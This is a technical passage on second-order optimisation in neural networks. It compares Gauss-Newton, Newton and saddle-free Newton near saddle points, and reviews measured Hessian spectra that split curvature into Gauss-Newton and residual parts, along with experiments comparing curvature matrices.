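One example of a saddle where G is invertible comes from the function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) uses to illustrate gradient descent. The function has a saddle at the origin and minima at y = 1 and y = −1. Up to a constant, it is the squared-error loss of a model with outputs x, y and y²/√2 and targets 0, 0 and √2. At the origin, G is the identity, S is diag(0, −2) and H is diag(1, −1), so the Gauss-Newton update matrix is diag(0, 2). Starting from y = 0.1, the first five steps of undamped Gauss-Newton give y = 0.197, 0.373, 0.624, 0.838 and 0.942. The distance from the saddle roughly doubles at first, and then y approaches the minimum at 1.

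### What repulsion guarantees

Lee and colleagues use this kind of linearisation to prove a theorem about whole training runs. If the update rule is continuously differentiable and its derivative is invertible everywhere, then the starting points from which the method converges to a critical point with an update eigenvalue larger than 1 in size form a set of measure zero. A random start therefore has probability zero of being one of them. For gradient descent, the conditions hold if α is below 1/L, where L is here the largest absolute value of any Hessian eigenvalue at any point. In their example, only starts on the x-axis lead to the saddle.

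They don't treat Gauss-Newton. Its update matrix meets the eigenvalue condition, but the update isn't guaranteed to meet the condition on the derivative. In the example above, diag(0, 2) isn't invertible. If the damping μ is fixed and the derivative of (G + μI)⁻¹g is bounded over the whole parameter space, a small enough step size makes the update's derivative invertible everywhere, so the theorem also covers damped Gauss-Newton. For real networks, the derivative of (G + μI)⁻¹g may not be bounded.

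The theorem does not cover how long an optimiser takes to leave a saddle. Suppose it starts at distance 0.001 from the saddle, along a direction with curvature −0.01, and has to reach distance 1. With α = 0.1, gradient descent multiplies the distance by 1.001 each step and takes about 6,900 steps. Saddle-free Newton doubles the distance each step and takes 10 steps. The number of steps for Gauss-Newton depends on G. If the direction is in the null space of J, as it is when two copied neurons move apart, then γ = 0 and damped Gauss-Newton behaves like gradient descent with step size 1/μ. With μ = 0.1, it takes 73 steps. If instead γ = 10 and S nearly cancels it, the distance grows by a factor of only about 1.001 each step, and Gauss-Newton is as slow as gradient descent.

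An undamped Gauss-Newton step along a shared eigenvector is κ/γ times as long as the saddle-free step, so it is too short where S only just outweighs G and too long where S dominates. The step has the right sign along the eigenvector in both cases, but length errors that differ between eigenvectors change the direction of the combined step.

Kungurtsev and Pevny (2018) similarly write in *Algorithms for Solving Optimization Problems Arising from Deep Neural Net Models* that a Gauss-Newton step moves away from the saddle, but that its scaling in the downhill direction is arbitrary and usually limited. "Usually limited" describes damped steps better than undamped ones. In the exponential network with targets 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3, hidden weights of 0.1 and −0.1 for the two neurons put the network slightly off the saddle. One undamped Gauss-Newton step then changes each hidden weight by about 2.1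 and raises the loss from 1.94 to about 1,900. This partly supports Rattray and Inoue, since the similar neurons do separate at once, but they move much too far.

Repulsion doesn't help in two cases. At the exact saddle the gradient is zero, so gradient descent, Newton, saddle-free Newton and Gauss-Newton don't move. Leaving requires noise or a deliberate step along a direction of negative curvature, which G can't provide. At a degenerate saddle, such as the origin for a chain of three weights, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, so the linearisation doesn't determine how the methods move nearby.

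### Deriving saddle-free Newton

Taking the absolute values of the Hessian's eigenvalues gives each step the right sign and length near a saddle. Dauphin and colleagues (2014) cite two earlier treatments of this idea. They also wanted to justify using |H|, the Hessian H with its eigenvalues replaced by their absolute values, away from critical points. They ask whether we are still minimising the same function if we simply replace H with |H|.

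Their answer starts from trust-region methods, which minimise a model of the loss within a region where the model is believed to be accurate. The classical version uses a quadratic model and a ball. Dauphin and colleagues use the linear model L(θ) + gᵀδ instead, and let the curvature define the region. The linear model is good as long as the second-order term is small, so they require

½|δᵀHδ| ≤ Δ

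for some tolerance Δ. They replace this constraint because it is hard to solve in more than one dimension. At a saddle it has a worse defect, which is that the region it defines is unbounded. For 5x² − y², the second-order term is zero all along the line y = √5·x, so the constraint allows steps of any length there, and the linear model can fall without limit.

The replacement comes from a short lemma. Write δᵢ for the component of δ along the i-th eigenvector. Then

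|δᵀHδ| = |Σ λᵢδᵢ²| ≤ Σ |λᵢ|δᵢ² = δᵀ|H|δ

So if δᵀ|H|δ is small, the second-order term is small too. The new region, δᵀ|H|δ ≤ Δ (they absorb the factor of ½ into Δ), is an ellipsoid as long as no eigenvalue is zero. A linear function always reaches its minimum over an ellipsoid on the boundary. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives g + 2ν|H|δ = 0, where ν is the multiplier, and therefore

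δ = −c|H|⁻¹g, with c = √(Δ / gᵀ|H|⁻¹g)

Dauphin and colleagues fold c into the learning rate, which leaves the step −|H|⁻¹g. If H is positive definite, this is Newton's step.

The derivation justifies the direction of the step but not its length, because the learning rate replaces the trust-region bound c. The exact step also requires the eigenvectors of H, which are impractical to compute for a large network. The practical version builds a small subspace from repeated Hessian-vector products, starting with the gradient, and takes absolute values of the eigenvalues only within that subspace. Zero eigenvalues still require some damping.

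### Five steps from the same point

The two-weight network, with output ab and target 1, has a saddle at the origin and a minimum at (1, 1). At (0.1, 0.1) the prediction error is −0.99, the gradient is (−0.099, −0.099) and the loss is 0.490. Along (1, 1), G has curvature 0.02 and S has curvature −0.99, for a true curvature of −0.97. The gradient has no component along (1, −1), so each step is just 0.099 divided by the method's curvature for (1, 1):

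| Method | Curvature used | Next point | Loss there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newton | −0.97 | (−0.002, −0.002) | 0.500 |
| Saddle-free Newton | 0.97 | (0.202, 0.202) | 0.460 |
| Gradient descent, α = 0.1 | 10 | (0.110, 0.110) | 0.488 |
| Gauss-Newton, undamped | 0.02 | (5.05, 5.05) | 300 |
| Gauss-Newton, damping 0.1 | 0.12 | (0.925, 0.925) | 0.010 |

Newton's method lands almost on the saddle with its first step and within 0.00000002 of it with its second. Saddle-free Newton continues to 0.42, then 1.17, then 1.03. Gradient descent moves away slowly and takes 31 steps to pass 0.9.

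G is singular here, so "undamped" means the shortest step that minimises the Gauss-Newton model. It moves in the right direction but nearly five times too far past the minimum's distance. Then it recovers. When both weights equal a, the undamped step takes a to

½(a + 1/a)

which is the ancient method for computing square roots, applied to the square root of 1. From 5.05 it goes to 2.62, 1.50, 1.08 and 1.003, and the sixth step is within 0.00001 of the minimum. The closer it starts to the saddle, the further it is thrown. From (0.001, 0.001), the first step goes to about (500, 500).

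The damped step looks like the best of the five because the damping was set to 0.1. G is so small near this saddle that the damping determines nearly the whole step. With damping 0.01, Gauss-Newton goes to (3.4, 3.4), where the loss is 56. With damping 1, it goes to (0.197, 0.197), almost the same point as saddle-free Newton, because the damping happens to match the size of the true curvature, which is about 1.

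### Missing positive curvature

If the methods start instead from (0.1, −0.1), the output is −0.01 and the loss is 0.510. The gradient points along (1, −1), the direction in which the loss curves upward at the saddle. G again has curvature 0.02, but S now adds 1.01, so the true curvature is 1.03. Both Newton and saddle-free Newton go to (0.002, −0.002), which is the right move because the loss along this direction is lowest at the saddle.

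Undamped Gauss-Newton uses a curvature about fifty times too small, so it jumps across the saddle to (−4.95, 4.95), where the loss is 325. With damping 0.1, it goes to (−0.742, 0.742) and the loss rises to 1.20. That damping worked well from (0.1, 0.1) but is too weak here. A damping of 1 brings the weights to (0.001, −0.001).

Gauss-Newton can also move away from a minimum when it omits positive curvature. If the last target in the three-output model above is changed from √2 to −√2, the origin becomes a minimum with H = diag(1, 3), but G is still the identity and S is diag(0, 2). The update matrix −G⁻¹S is diag(0, −2), so near the minimum each step overshoots in y and lands about twice as far away on the other side. Starting from y = 0.1, undamped Gauss-Newton ends up alternating between 0.577 and −0.577. This is an example of what Mizutani and Dreyfus call the large-residual problem, where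 S remains substantial at the solution because the errors are large or the model is strongly curved. With damping above 0.5, or a step size below two thirds, the method converges to the minimum from nearby points.

### Stalling where the Jacobian loses rank

Gauss-Newton can also get stuck at a point that isn't critical. This problem was known before the debate about saddles in neural networks, and it has a different cause from Gauss-Newton's failure at saddle points. Mizutani and Dreyfus list it among the method's weaknesses, as do Dauphin and colleagues.

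Powell (1968), in *A FORTRAN Subroutine for Solving Systems of Non-Linear Algebraic Equations*, considers n equations f(x) = 0 in n unknowns. When the Jacobian J is invertible, the Gauss-Newton step δ solves Jδ = −f, as in Newton's method for equations. A common safeguard is a line search, which multiplies the step by a positive number chosen to lower the sum of squares F = Σfₖ². The initial slope of F along δ is −2F, so some positive multiple of the step always lowers F. But as J approaches a singular matrix, the direction of δ usually approaches the null space of J, where the slope of F is zero. The multiple can then shrink so quickly that the search stalls.

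Powell's companion paper of 1970 contains an example with two equations, which the software test file *test singular3* reproduces:

f₁ = x₁, f₂ = 10x₁/(x₁ + 0.1) + 2x₂²

The only solution is (0, 0), and J is singular wherever x₂ = 0. Starting from (3, 1), with each line search stopping at the first minimum it finds, Gauss-Newton moves to about (1.82, −0.12) and then to (1.80, 0.01). After that, the full Gauss-Newton step is more than 10,000 times longer than its useful part, the line search cuts it down to almost nothing, and x₁ stays near 1.80. The slope of ½F in x₁ there is 4.4, so plain gradient descent would easily move away from this point.

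The 2001 report *On the Convergence of Newton Iterations to Non-Stationary Points* analyses when this happens and attributes it to the interaction between the Newton direction and the quantity that the line search is meant to reduce. The usual convergence guarantee rules out this failure by assumption. In *Variable projection framework for the reduced-rank matrix approximation problem by weighted least-squares* (2025), the conditions are that the set of points with loss no higher than at the start is bounded and that the Jacobian J has full rank at every iteration. In Powell's example, J has full rank at every iterate and loses it only in the limit, so the second condition must be strengthened to keep J a fixed distance from losing rank.

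The Levenberg-Marquardt method avoids this failure by damping, which adds μI to JᵀJ. Powell preferred this method because it breaks down only at a stationary point of F. If no eigenvalue of G exceeds M, the cosine of the angle between the step and the downhill direction −g is at least μ/(M + μ), so the step can't become perpendicular to the gradient. In the example, a damping of 4 moves x₁ from 1.80 to 0.93 and lowers ½F from 46.5 to 41.2. Powell's subroutine uses a compromise that takes less computation, shifting towards steepest descent when the Newton iteration seems to diverge.

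Rank loss and saddles are easy to confuse because they often occur at the same places. In a network with more parameters than training outputs, a critical point with nonzero squared error satisfies Jᵀr = 0 with r ≠ 0, which is possible only if the rows of J are linearly dependent. So every saddle of such a network lies where J has lost rank. But J can also lose rank away from a saddle, as it does at Powell's stalling point, where the gradient is nonzero. A method can leave that point without adding S to the curvature matrix.

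### Whether to trust negative curvature

Martens offers several reasons for preferring G to H, under the heading of speculation.

Martens argues that the loss's curvature must become nonnegative within a short distance along any direction, because the loss is convex in the outputs and bounded below. Mistakenly relying on positive curvature is safer, since at worst it underestimates how much the loss will eventually rise. Martens also distrusts the positive curvature in S because he suspects that curvature from the network often changes sign.

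Weak negative curvature can extend a long way. If the loss starts at L, doesn't slope upward at first, and bends downward at a rate of at least κ over a distance s, it falls by at least ½κs². The loss can't go below zero, so s is at most √(2L/κ). For L = ½, this limit is 1 if κ is 1 and 10 if κ is 0.01. In the two-weight network, the loss bends downward for 58% of the straight path from the saddle to the minimum. How far negative curvature extends in real networks has to be measured.

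Another reason is that contributions from different examples can cancel in S but not in G. Martens compares this to estimating the scale of a near-zero mean when the individual values have both signs. Suppose that, along some direction, every example contributes 1 to G, while half the examples contribute 10 to S and the other half −10. The true curvature is 1. A random batch of four examples from a large training set always gives the right value for G, but the estimate of H ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative 31% of the time. In those cases, an optimiser that followed negative curvature would be responding to sampling noise. Martens adds that even in the full sum, negative curvature from some examples can cancel positive curvature from others, which is undesirable if the positive part is more reliable.

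Kungurtsev and Pevny take the opposite view, that a direction of negative curvature offers "a strong and reliable direction of decrease". Under one assumption, this comes with a guarantee. Let v be a unit vector with vᵀHv = −κ, and choose its sign so that the gradient doesn't slope upward along it. Assume that the curvature changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. Then

L(θ + sv) ≤ L(θ) − ½κs² + (ρ/6)s³

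The right-hand side is lowest at s = 2κ/ρ, where the loss has fallen by at least

2κ³/(3ρ²)

This holds even at the exact saddle, where every gradient-based step is zero. It also limits how many steps an optimiser can take along directions of strong negative curvature. If κ is at least ε at the start of each such step, the step lowers the loss by at least 2ε³/(3ρ²). Because the loss can't fall below zero, the number of these steps is at most a constant times 1/ε³.

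Kohler and colleagues report the same rate for two kinds of method that use H: trust-region methods and cubic regularisation, which adds a penalty on the cube of the step length. Both reach a point where H has no eigenvalue below −ε in at most the order of 1/ε³ iterations. No comparable guarantee exists for methods based on G, because a method that never computes negative curvature can't be used to check that none is left. The repulsion result is weaker because it rules out convergence to a strict saddle from almost every starting point but doesn't limit the time spent near one.

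The guarantee and Martens's objection about distance are compatible. The constant ρ measures how quickly negative curvature can disappear, and the guaranteed progress is inversely proportional to ρ². If ρ is large, the safe step is short and the gain may not justify the computation needed to find v. Both also depend on the accuracy of the curvature estimate. Kohler and colleagues note that the rates still hold when the optimiser uses only samples of the data. But Kungurtsev and Pevny computed negative-curvature steps on small batches and found that their method converged only if it went through the batches in a fixed order. When they picked batches at random, the loss eventually rose.

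## Measured Hessian spectra

Researchers can prove algebraically that all negative curvature comes from S, but they have to measure how large S is in a trained network and how far a downward bend extends. They have done so mostly by estimating the spectra (the full sets of eigenvalues) of H, G and S. In trained classifiers, the few largest eigenvalues of H usually come from G. In many networks, most of the small positive eigenvalues of H come from S.

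### Estimating a spectrum from matrix-vector products

Programs can't store the full Hessian of a large network, but an algorithm that Cornelius Lanczos published in 1950 estimates the spectrum from products Hv alone. It starts from a random unit vector v. Let wᵢ be the square of v's component along the i-th eigenvector. These weights add up to 1, and each averages 1/p over random choices of v. Multiplying v by H repeatedly gives the sums

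vᵀHᵏv = Σ wᵢλᵢᵏ

The algorithm uses m products to build an m-by-m matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix, with suitable weights, reproduce these sums for every k up to 2m − 1. Each of the m eigenvalues represents a group of Hessian eigenvalues. In a network with a million parameters, an eigenvalue with weight 0.01 represents roughly 10,000 of them. The same procedure gives the spectra of G and S from the products Gv and Sv.

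The m values never lie outside the range of the true eigenvalues. Rounding errors aside, a negative value therefore proves that H has negative curvature. Eigenvalues near zero are harder to resolve. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. By this rule, ten steps resolve eigenvalues down to 1% of the largest, and 1,200 steps resolve them down to less than a millionth. Rounding also creates false copies of eigenvalues unless the program stores all its earlier vectors and corrects each new one against them. For a model with 168 million parameters, Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes to store these vectors.

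### A few large eigenvalues and a bulk near zero

The Hessian of a trained classifier typically has a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few much larger positive outliers. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) studied this pattern in networks small enough to calculate the eigenvalues exactly. They generated points in 2 to 50 clusters and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 30 units to identify each point's cluster. The number of outliers after training matched the number of clusters, though the count depends somewhat on the cutoff used to separate outliers from the bulk. In one run with 20 clusters, a cutoff at the widest gap between eigenvalues gave 4 outliers, while a cutoff at the bend in the eigenvalue curve gave 21.

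G can explain these outliers. It is a sum of terms built from the outputs' gradients on each example, and if examples of the same class have similar gradients, the terms add up along about k directions. Sagun and colleagues also argue that S is negligible late in training. They assume that the loss's gradients with respect to the outputs are uncorrelated with the network's second derivatives across examples, so that the terms in S cancel.

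They support this with the size of the negative eigenvalues, which can only come from S. They trained networks with 10 to 70 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, and continued well after the loss had stopped improving noticeably. Negative eigenvalues remained, in about the same proportion at every network size, so none of the networks had reached a minimum. But these eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller in absolute value than the outliers.

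This is weak evidence that S is negligible. The smallest eigenvalue of S is never above that of H, so the negative eigenvalues of H give only a lower bound on the size of S. S could also be much smaller than the outliers and still exceed G in the bulk.

In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) tested this by estimating the spectra of G and S separately. The main network was VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters. Papyan trained it on several image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), for 200 to 350 passes through the data. Most estimates used 128 Lanczos steps.

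On MNIST, with 5,000 images per class, G had outliers at nearly the same places as H, while S had none. On the training images, the bulk of H's spectrum closely followed that of S. G contributed more on the test images, where its bulk was comparable in size to H's and it produced the upper tail of H's bulk.

The balance also shifted during training. On CIFAR-10, the eigenvalues of G grew until about when the training error stopped falling quickly, then shrank until they were negligible beside those of S. Papyan concludes that S is never negligible, contrary to what Sagun and colleagues suggested. The theorem that S vanishes at a perfect fit doesn't apply here, because under cross-entropy even a classifier with no errors has nonzero output gradients.

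### Random-matrix models of the two parts

In 2014, Dauphin and colleagues trained small networks on shrunken MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and used Newton's method to search for critical points from many starting positions. At each point where a search ended, they recorded the error and the fraction of Hessian eigenvalues that were negative. The fraction rose with the error, and the plotted points lay close to a curve.

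They had expected such a curve from the theory of random functions. The eigenvalues of a large symmetric matrix with independent random entries have a semicircular distribution centred on zero. At the critical points of a random function of many variables, the semicircle is shifted by an amount that depends on the function's value. Where the value is high, the shift is small and nearly half the eigenvalues are negative. As the value falls, the semicircle moves to the right until its left edge passes zero and the only critical points left are minima.

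Suppose the semicircle has radius R and its left edge is at −δ. Near the edge, the density of eigenvalues grows as the square root of the distance from the edge. The fraction of negative eigenvalues is therefore about

0.6 (δ/R)^(3/2)

when δ is small. If the edge is a tenth of a radius below zero, just under 2% of the eigenvalues are negative.

In 2017 Pennington and Bahri refined this picture by modelling G and S separately. For squared error, they treat J as a matrix of independent random entries, which makes G = (1/n)JᵀJ a random covariance matrix. They treat S as a random symmetric matrix, independent of G, whose eigenvalues follow a semicircle distribution. The semicircle's radius is 2√(2L) in units where the entries of J have variance 1, so S shrinks as the loss L falls.

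Let φ = p/n be the number of parameters per training example. If φ is close to zero, G is close to the identity, so H has negative eigenvalues once the semicircle's radius exceeds 1, which happens at L = 1/8. For φ up to 1, the threshold is

L_c = (1 − 20φ − 8φ² + (1 + 8φ)^(3/2)) / 16

Below L_c, every critical point in the model is a minimum. Just above L_c, the fraction of negative eigenvalues grows as the 3/2 power of L − L_c, again because of the square-root edge. L_c is 0.044 at φ = ¼, 0.011 at φ = ½ and zero at φ = 1. With at least as many parameters as examples, G has eigenvalues at or arbitrarily close to zero, and the model predicts negative curvature at any nonzero loss. This prediction is consistent with the small negative eigenvalues that Sagun and colleagues found at the end of training.

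The measured spectra of both parts differ from the model's. Papyan estimated the spectrum of S for VGG11 on MNIST test images. Like the model's semicircle, it was almost perfectly symmetric about zero, but it had no sharp edge. Its density fell off as a power of |λ|, with an exponent of −2.7 or −2.2 depending on the estimation method. The model's loss threshold depends on the semicircle's edge, so with a gradual tail, some negative eigenvalues can remain at losses well below that threshold.

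G departs from the model because gradients from related examples are not independent. A covariance matrix with independent entries has only one cluster of eigenvalues. For each training image, Papyan takes the gradient the image would produce under each possible label, then groups these gradients by true class and assumed label. The averages for the true classes produce the outliers. Differences between groups within a class produce a second cluster of smaller eigenvalues, and differences between images within a group produce a third.

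### Searches that stop where the gradient is not zero

The 2014 curve is evidence about saddles only if the searches ended at critical points. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) question this in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*. Many searches are designed to reduce half the squared length of the gradient g, ½‖g‖². The gradient of ½‖g‖² is Hg, which is zero at critical points but also wherever a nonzero g lies in the null space of H.

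The one-parameter function x³ + x shows the problem. Its slope, 3x² + 1, is lowest at x = 0, where the second derivative is zero. A search that reduces the slope's size stops there, although the slope is 1 and the function keeps falling to the left. Frye and colleagues call such points gradient-flat and report that searches on neural network losses often converge to or pass through them. Powell's stalling point has the same cause, with f = 0 in place of g = 0 and J in place of H.

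A loose tolerance for "zero gradient" can therefore let these points pass as saddles. Negative eigenvalues are also harder to count there, because the Hessian is singular or nearly singular and small numerical errors can change the sign of an eigenvalue near zero. The link between error and negative curvature may still hold at typical points of the loss surface, but it doesn't establish that the high-loss critical points of real networks are almost all saddles.

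### How far negative curvature extends

Martens argued that negative curvature must give way to nonnegative curvature within a short distance, while Kungurtsev and Pevny considered it a reliable direction of descent. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, measured the distance directly. They trained a convolutional ReLU network with about 3.3 million parameters on MNIST, using RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size. At various stages, they computed the most positive and most negative eigenvalues with their eigenvectors. They then evaluated the true loss at

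θ − α(gᵀv)v

for each eigenvector v. With α = 1, this is a full gradient descent step restricted to that direction.

Along the direction of largest positive curvature, the quadratic approximation stayed acceptable up to α = 1. Along the most negative direction, it was reasonable for small α but quickly failed beyond α = 0.05. A parabola fitted to the true loss from α = −1 to α = 1 always had greater curvature than the Hessian eigenvalue, and the difference was larger where the eigenvalue was negative. So the loss bends downward less over a longer distance than it does locally, as Martens expected. The optimiser's actual steps were short enough for the approximation to hold.

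Alain and colleagues next searched along each eigenvector for the α that gave the lowest loss. For positive eigenvalues, the best α was close to 1/λ, which is Newton's step. For negative eigenvalues, it had no clear relation to λ and was not 1/|λ|, the value that saddle-free Newton uses. They suggest that the optimiser may also need the third derivative. The guarantee for steps along negative curvature gives a reason for this, because its safe step, 2κ/ρ, depends on both the curvature, −κ, and how quickly the curvature changes, ρ.

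The single directions that could reduce the loss most had negative curvature, although directions of positive curvature offered a larger total reduction because there were many more of them. During training, the possible reductions shrank along the positive directions but not along the negative ones. Alain and colleagues conclude that current optimisers exploit negative curvature poorly. Another possibility is that the optimiser does use each direction of negative curvature, but new ones keep appearing.

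These experiments cover one optimiser and mainly one network and dataset. They also compare fewer than 0.01% of the eigenvalues, because the program computed only the largest in absolute value. The size of each step is proportional to the slope gᵀv, so the method can't measure how much the loss falls when starting from an exact saddle, where every slope is zero.

### Spectra of language models

Meterez and colleagues estimated the spectra of G and H for a language model with 150 million parameters, not counting the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. They trained it on 3 billion tokens of web text with batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. At 10%, 50% and 100% of training, they ran 1,200 Lanczos steps, computing each matrix-vector product over 10 million tokens.

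The largest eigenvalues of G and H agreed at every batch size. For the two smaller batch sizes, the spectrum had a distinct head of about 8,000 eigenvalues, close to the vocabulary size. This resembles the one outlier per class in image classifiers, since each possible next token is a class for a language model. Their eigenvectors lay mostly in the final layer, which produces the token scores.

G and H differed more in the tail, where the i-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly as i^(−0.96) for G but as i^(−0.65) for H. If i increases a hundredfold, the eigenvalue of G falls by a factor of 83 and that of H by a factor of 20. We would expect this if S adds many small eigenvalues, but Meterez and colleagues didn't estimate the spectrum of S. Their estimates for H are less precise than those for G, because the algorithm has to resolve large eigenvalues of both signs before it reaches the tail.

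Rescaling the parameters as the optimiser does changes the comparison. The optimiser, Adam, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. Dividing the Hessian in the same way gives the curvature relevant to Adam. With batches of 64 sequences, the largest negative eigenvalues of this rescaled Hessian were as large in magnitude as the largest positive ones, and with batches of 1,024 they were significantly larger.

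By Sylvester's law, Adam's rescaling can change the sizes of the negative eigenvalues but not their number. The eigenvectors with large negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the first weight matrix of the feedforward networks inside the Transformer blocks. Meterez and colleagues suggest that some neurons there almost never activate, so their gradients are tiny and Adam divides by numbers close to zero. Whether G or S has the larger eigenvalues can therefore depend on the scale of the parameters.

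Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, examined a much larger model, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, on Wikipedia text. They estimated that the Hessian has extremely large negative eigenvalues. They didn't separate G from S, but S must have an eigenvalue at least as negative as the Hessian's most negative one, so S is large in this model if the estimate is right.

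The estimate uses only ten Lanczos steps, without correction for rounding. They also approximated each product Hv by the difference between the gradients at two nearby points. The result is sensitive to the distance between those points. In their tests on a model with 160 million parameters, outliers appeared at distances between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 or 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. They call the large model's spectrum "only indicative", partly because they don't know what data OpenAI trained it on.

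Granziol and Juarev also used smaller models to test the premise behind layer-wise methods, that the blocks within layers dominate the Hessian. They multiplied the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model by random vectors, with and without the blocks between layers. If those blocks were negligible, the two results would point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine near 1. The average cosine was 0.31, and for a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on code it was 0.004. In a plain ReLU network, all of S lies in the blocks between layers, but in these models part of the difference may come from G.

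### S between layers and along random directions

Two further studies from 2026 measured S relative to G without estimating whole spectra. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh used the Hessian with respect to activations instead of parameters. For pairs of layers, they divided the Frobenius norm of the block of S (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by that of the block of G. Most of the table comes from networks with six hidden layers and layer normalisation, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with different activation functions. The last row is for the queries and keys of a small attention model that they trained on synthetic data.

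| Network | S/G before training | S/G after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Softplus | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| SiLU | 1.97 | 0.36 |
| GELU | 2.30 | 0.52 |
| Attention, queries and keys | 57.5 | 69.3 |

Softplus, SiLU and GELU are smooth approximations of ReLU. In a ReLU network without normalisation, the ratio was below one in ten million, as theory predicts for this activation. In ResNet-18, an 11-million-parameter image classifier, trained with SiLU, the ratio after training was 0.43 within a stage and 0.15 between stages three apart.

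S was therefore smaller than G after training everywhere except in attention. But the activation version of S can be zero where the parameter version isn't, so we can't use these ratios to judge how well G approximates the Hessian for an optimiser that changes parameters.

PLATE (Cosentino, 2026) is a method for training a network on a new task without erasing what it has already learned. Its theory neglects S. To check this approximation, Cosentino took networks that had learned a first task on MNIST, computed vᵀHv and vᵀGv along about 1,890 unit directions v, and subtracted to get vᵀSv. Along generic directions in parameter space, the median ratio of |vᵀSv| to vᵀGv was about 350. The ratio was similar for directions available to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds low-rank updates to the weights, and about 21 for PLATE's own directions.

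S can contribute more curvature than G along a random direction, even if the largest eigenvalues of H come from G. Suppose a network has a million parameters, ten of G's eigenvalues are 10 and the rest are 0, and half of S's eigenvalues are 1 and half are −1. The ten largest eigenvalues of H are then between 9 and 11 and come from G, while nearly all the rest are 1 or −1. Along a random unit direction, G's average curvature is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by a million, or 0.0001. The positive and negative contributions of S mostly cancel, but the remainder is typically about 0.001 in magnitude, ten times G's average.

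This alone doesn't explain a ratio of 350 in a small network. If G had ten eigenvalues larger than any in S, and the eigenvalues of S added up to zero, a median ratio of 350 would require more than ten million parameters. MNIST networks are usually much smaller. G may have become smaller than S even at the top of the spectrum, as it did late in Papyan's CIFAR-10 runs, or the eigenvalues of S may not have added up to zero. Cosentino also computed the curvatures on batches of data, which can raise the ratio because the contributions of different examples to S have less chance to cancel. The ratio uses absolute values, so it doesn't show how many of the directions had negative curvature.

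### From one point to a training run

A spectrum describes the curvature at one setting of the parameters. As an optimiser changes the parameters, the Hessian's eigenvectors can turn even if its spectrum stays the same. Alain and colleagues tested this by fixing an eigenvector at one step of training and computing the curvature along it at other steps. Along the top eigenvector, the curvature stayed high and followed the largest eigenvalue. Along the most negative eigenvector from step 2,500, the curvature was positive at many other steps, even though H still had negative eigenvalues. An optimiser that averages curvature over many steps could therefore track the top directions but would tend to lose the negative ones.

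Meterez and colleagues measured how long a local approximation remains useful. Starting from saved checkpoints, they continued training on a quadratic model with curvature matrix G and compared the drop in the true loss with the drop from normal training. From the checkpoint at 10% of training, the two drops agreed to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the full run. From the checkpoint at 90%, they agreed for between 8.4% and 10% of the full run, and 10% was the longest period tested. The learning rate also fell towards the end of these runs, so the late steps were shorter.

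Eigenvalues also don't show where the gradient points. For a quadratic model with positive curvature, the possible drop in loss along an eigenvector uᵢ is (gᵀuᵢ)²/(2λᵢ), so a direction with a small eigenvalue can matter more than one with a large eigenvalue. Meterez and colleagues found that, at the end of training, this quantity fell slowly down the tail for the rescaled version of G, roughly as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2). If it fell as i^(−0.15) throughout, the first 100,000 of ten million directions would account for only about 2% of the possible improvement. Close agreement between G and H at the top of the spectrum therefore doesn't mean that the two matrices lead to similar training.

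## Training runs that compare curvature matrices

Researchers test whether leaving out S matters in practice by training networks with different curvature matrices and comparing the results. A method based on H also needs a rule for negative eigenvalues. It can keep their signs (as Newton's method does), take their absolute values, set them to zero, or cancel them with damping. Most experiments change both this rule and something else, so it is hard to tell which change caused the difference in results.

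### Saddle-free Newton in 2014

Dauphin and colleagues shrank MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 10 by 10 pixels and used networks small enough that they could compute every step exactly. They compared gradient descent, damped Newton and saddle-free Newton. They chose the settings for gradient descent by random search and picked the damping for the other two from a small set of values at each update. All three methods reached similar training errors in the smallest networks, but saddle-free Newton did much better than the others in larger ones. On MNIST, saddle-free Newton's error fell sharply around the tenth pass through the data, while the other two methods seemed stuck.

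Dauphin and colleagues take this as evidence that the other methods were trapped near saddles. Damped Newton and saddle-free Newton use the same H, so the gap between them must come from how they treat negative eigenvalues, but that gap can arise without a saddle. Suppose the most negative eigenvalue is −1, so damped Newton needs a damping of about 1.1. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, its step then covers only 0.9% of the distance to the bottom of the parabola, while saddle-free Newton can cover nearly all of it. A single direction of negative curvature therefore slows damped Newton in every direction of small positive curvature, and this can happen anywhere H has a negative eigenvalue.

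They also trained a deep autoencoder with seven hidden layers on full-size MNIST images. Gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Starting from there, saddle-free Newton reduced the error to 0.57. The best earlier result was 0.69, from Martens's 2010 Hessian-free method, which uses G.

This is weak evidence that |H| is better than G. The 0.69 comes from Martens's paper, and nobody ran the Gauss-Newton method from the point where gradient descent had stalled, or with the same budget. The autoencoder was also too large for exact steps, so the program worked in a subspace of 500 directions and searched within it for the best damping at every step. The subspace and the search could both have lowered the error even if negative curvature contributed nothing.

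A recurrent network with 120 hidden units, trained to predict the next character of English text, showed the same pattern. This time Dauphin and colleagues also tried a damped truncated Newton method from the point where training had stalled, "without much success". This comparison is fairer because both methods started from the same point, but the objection about damping still applies.

### Exact Newton steps and the zero function

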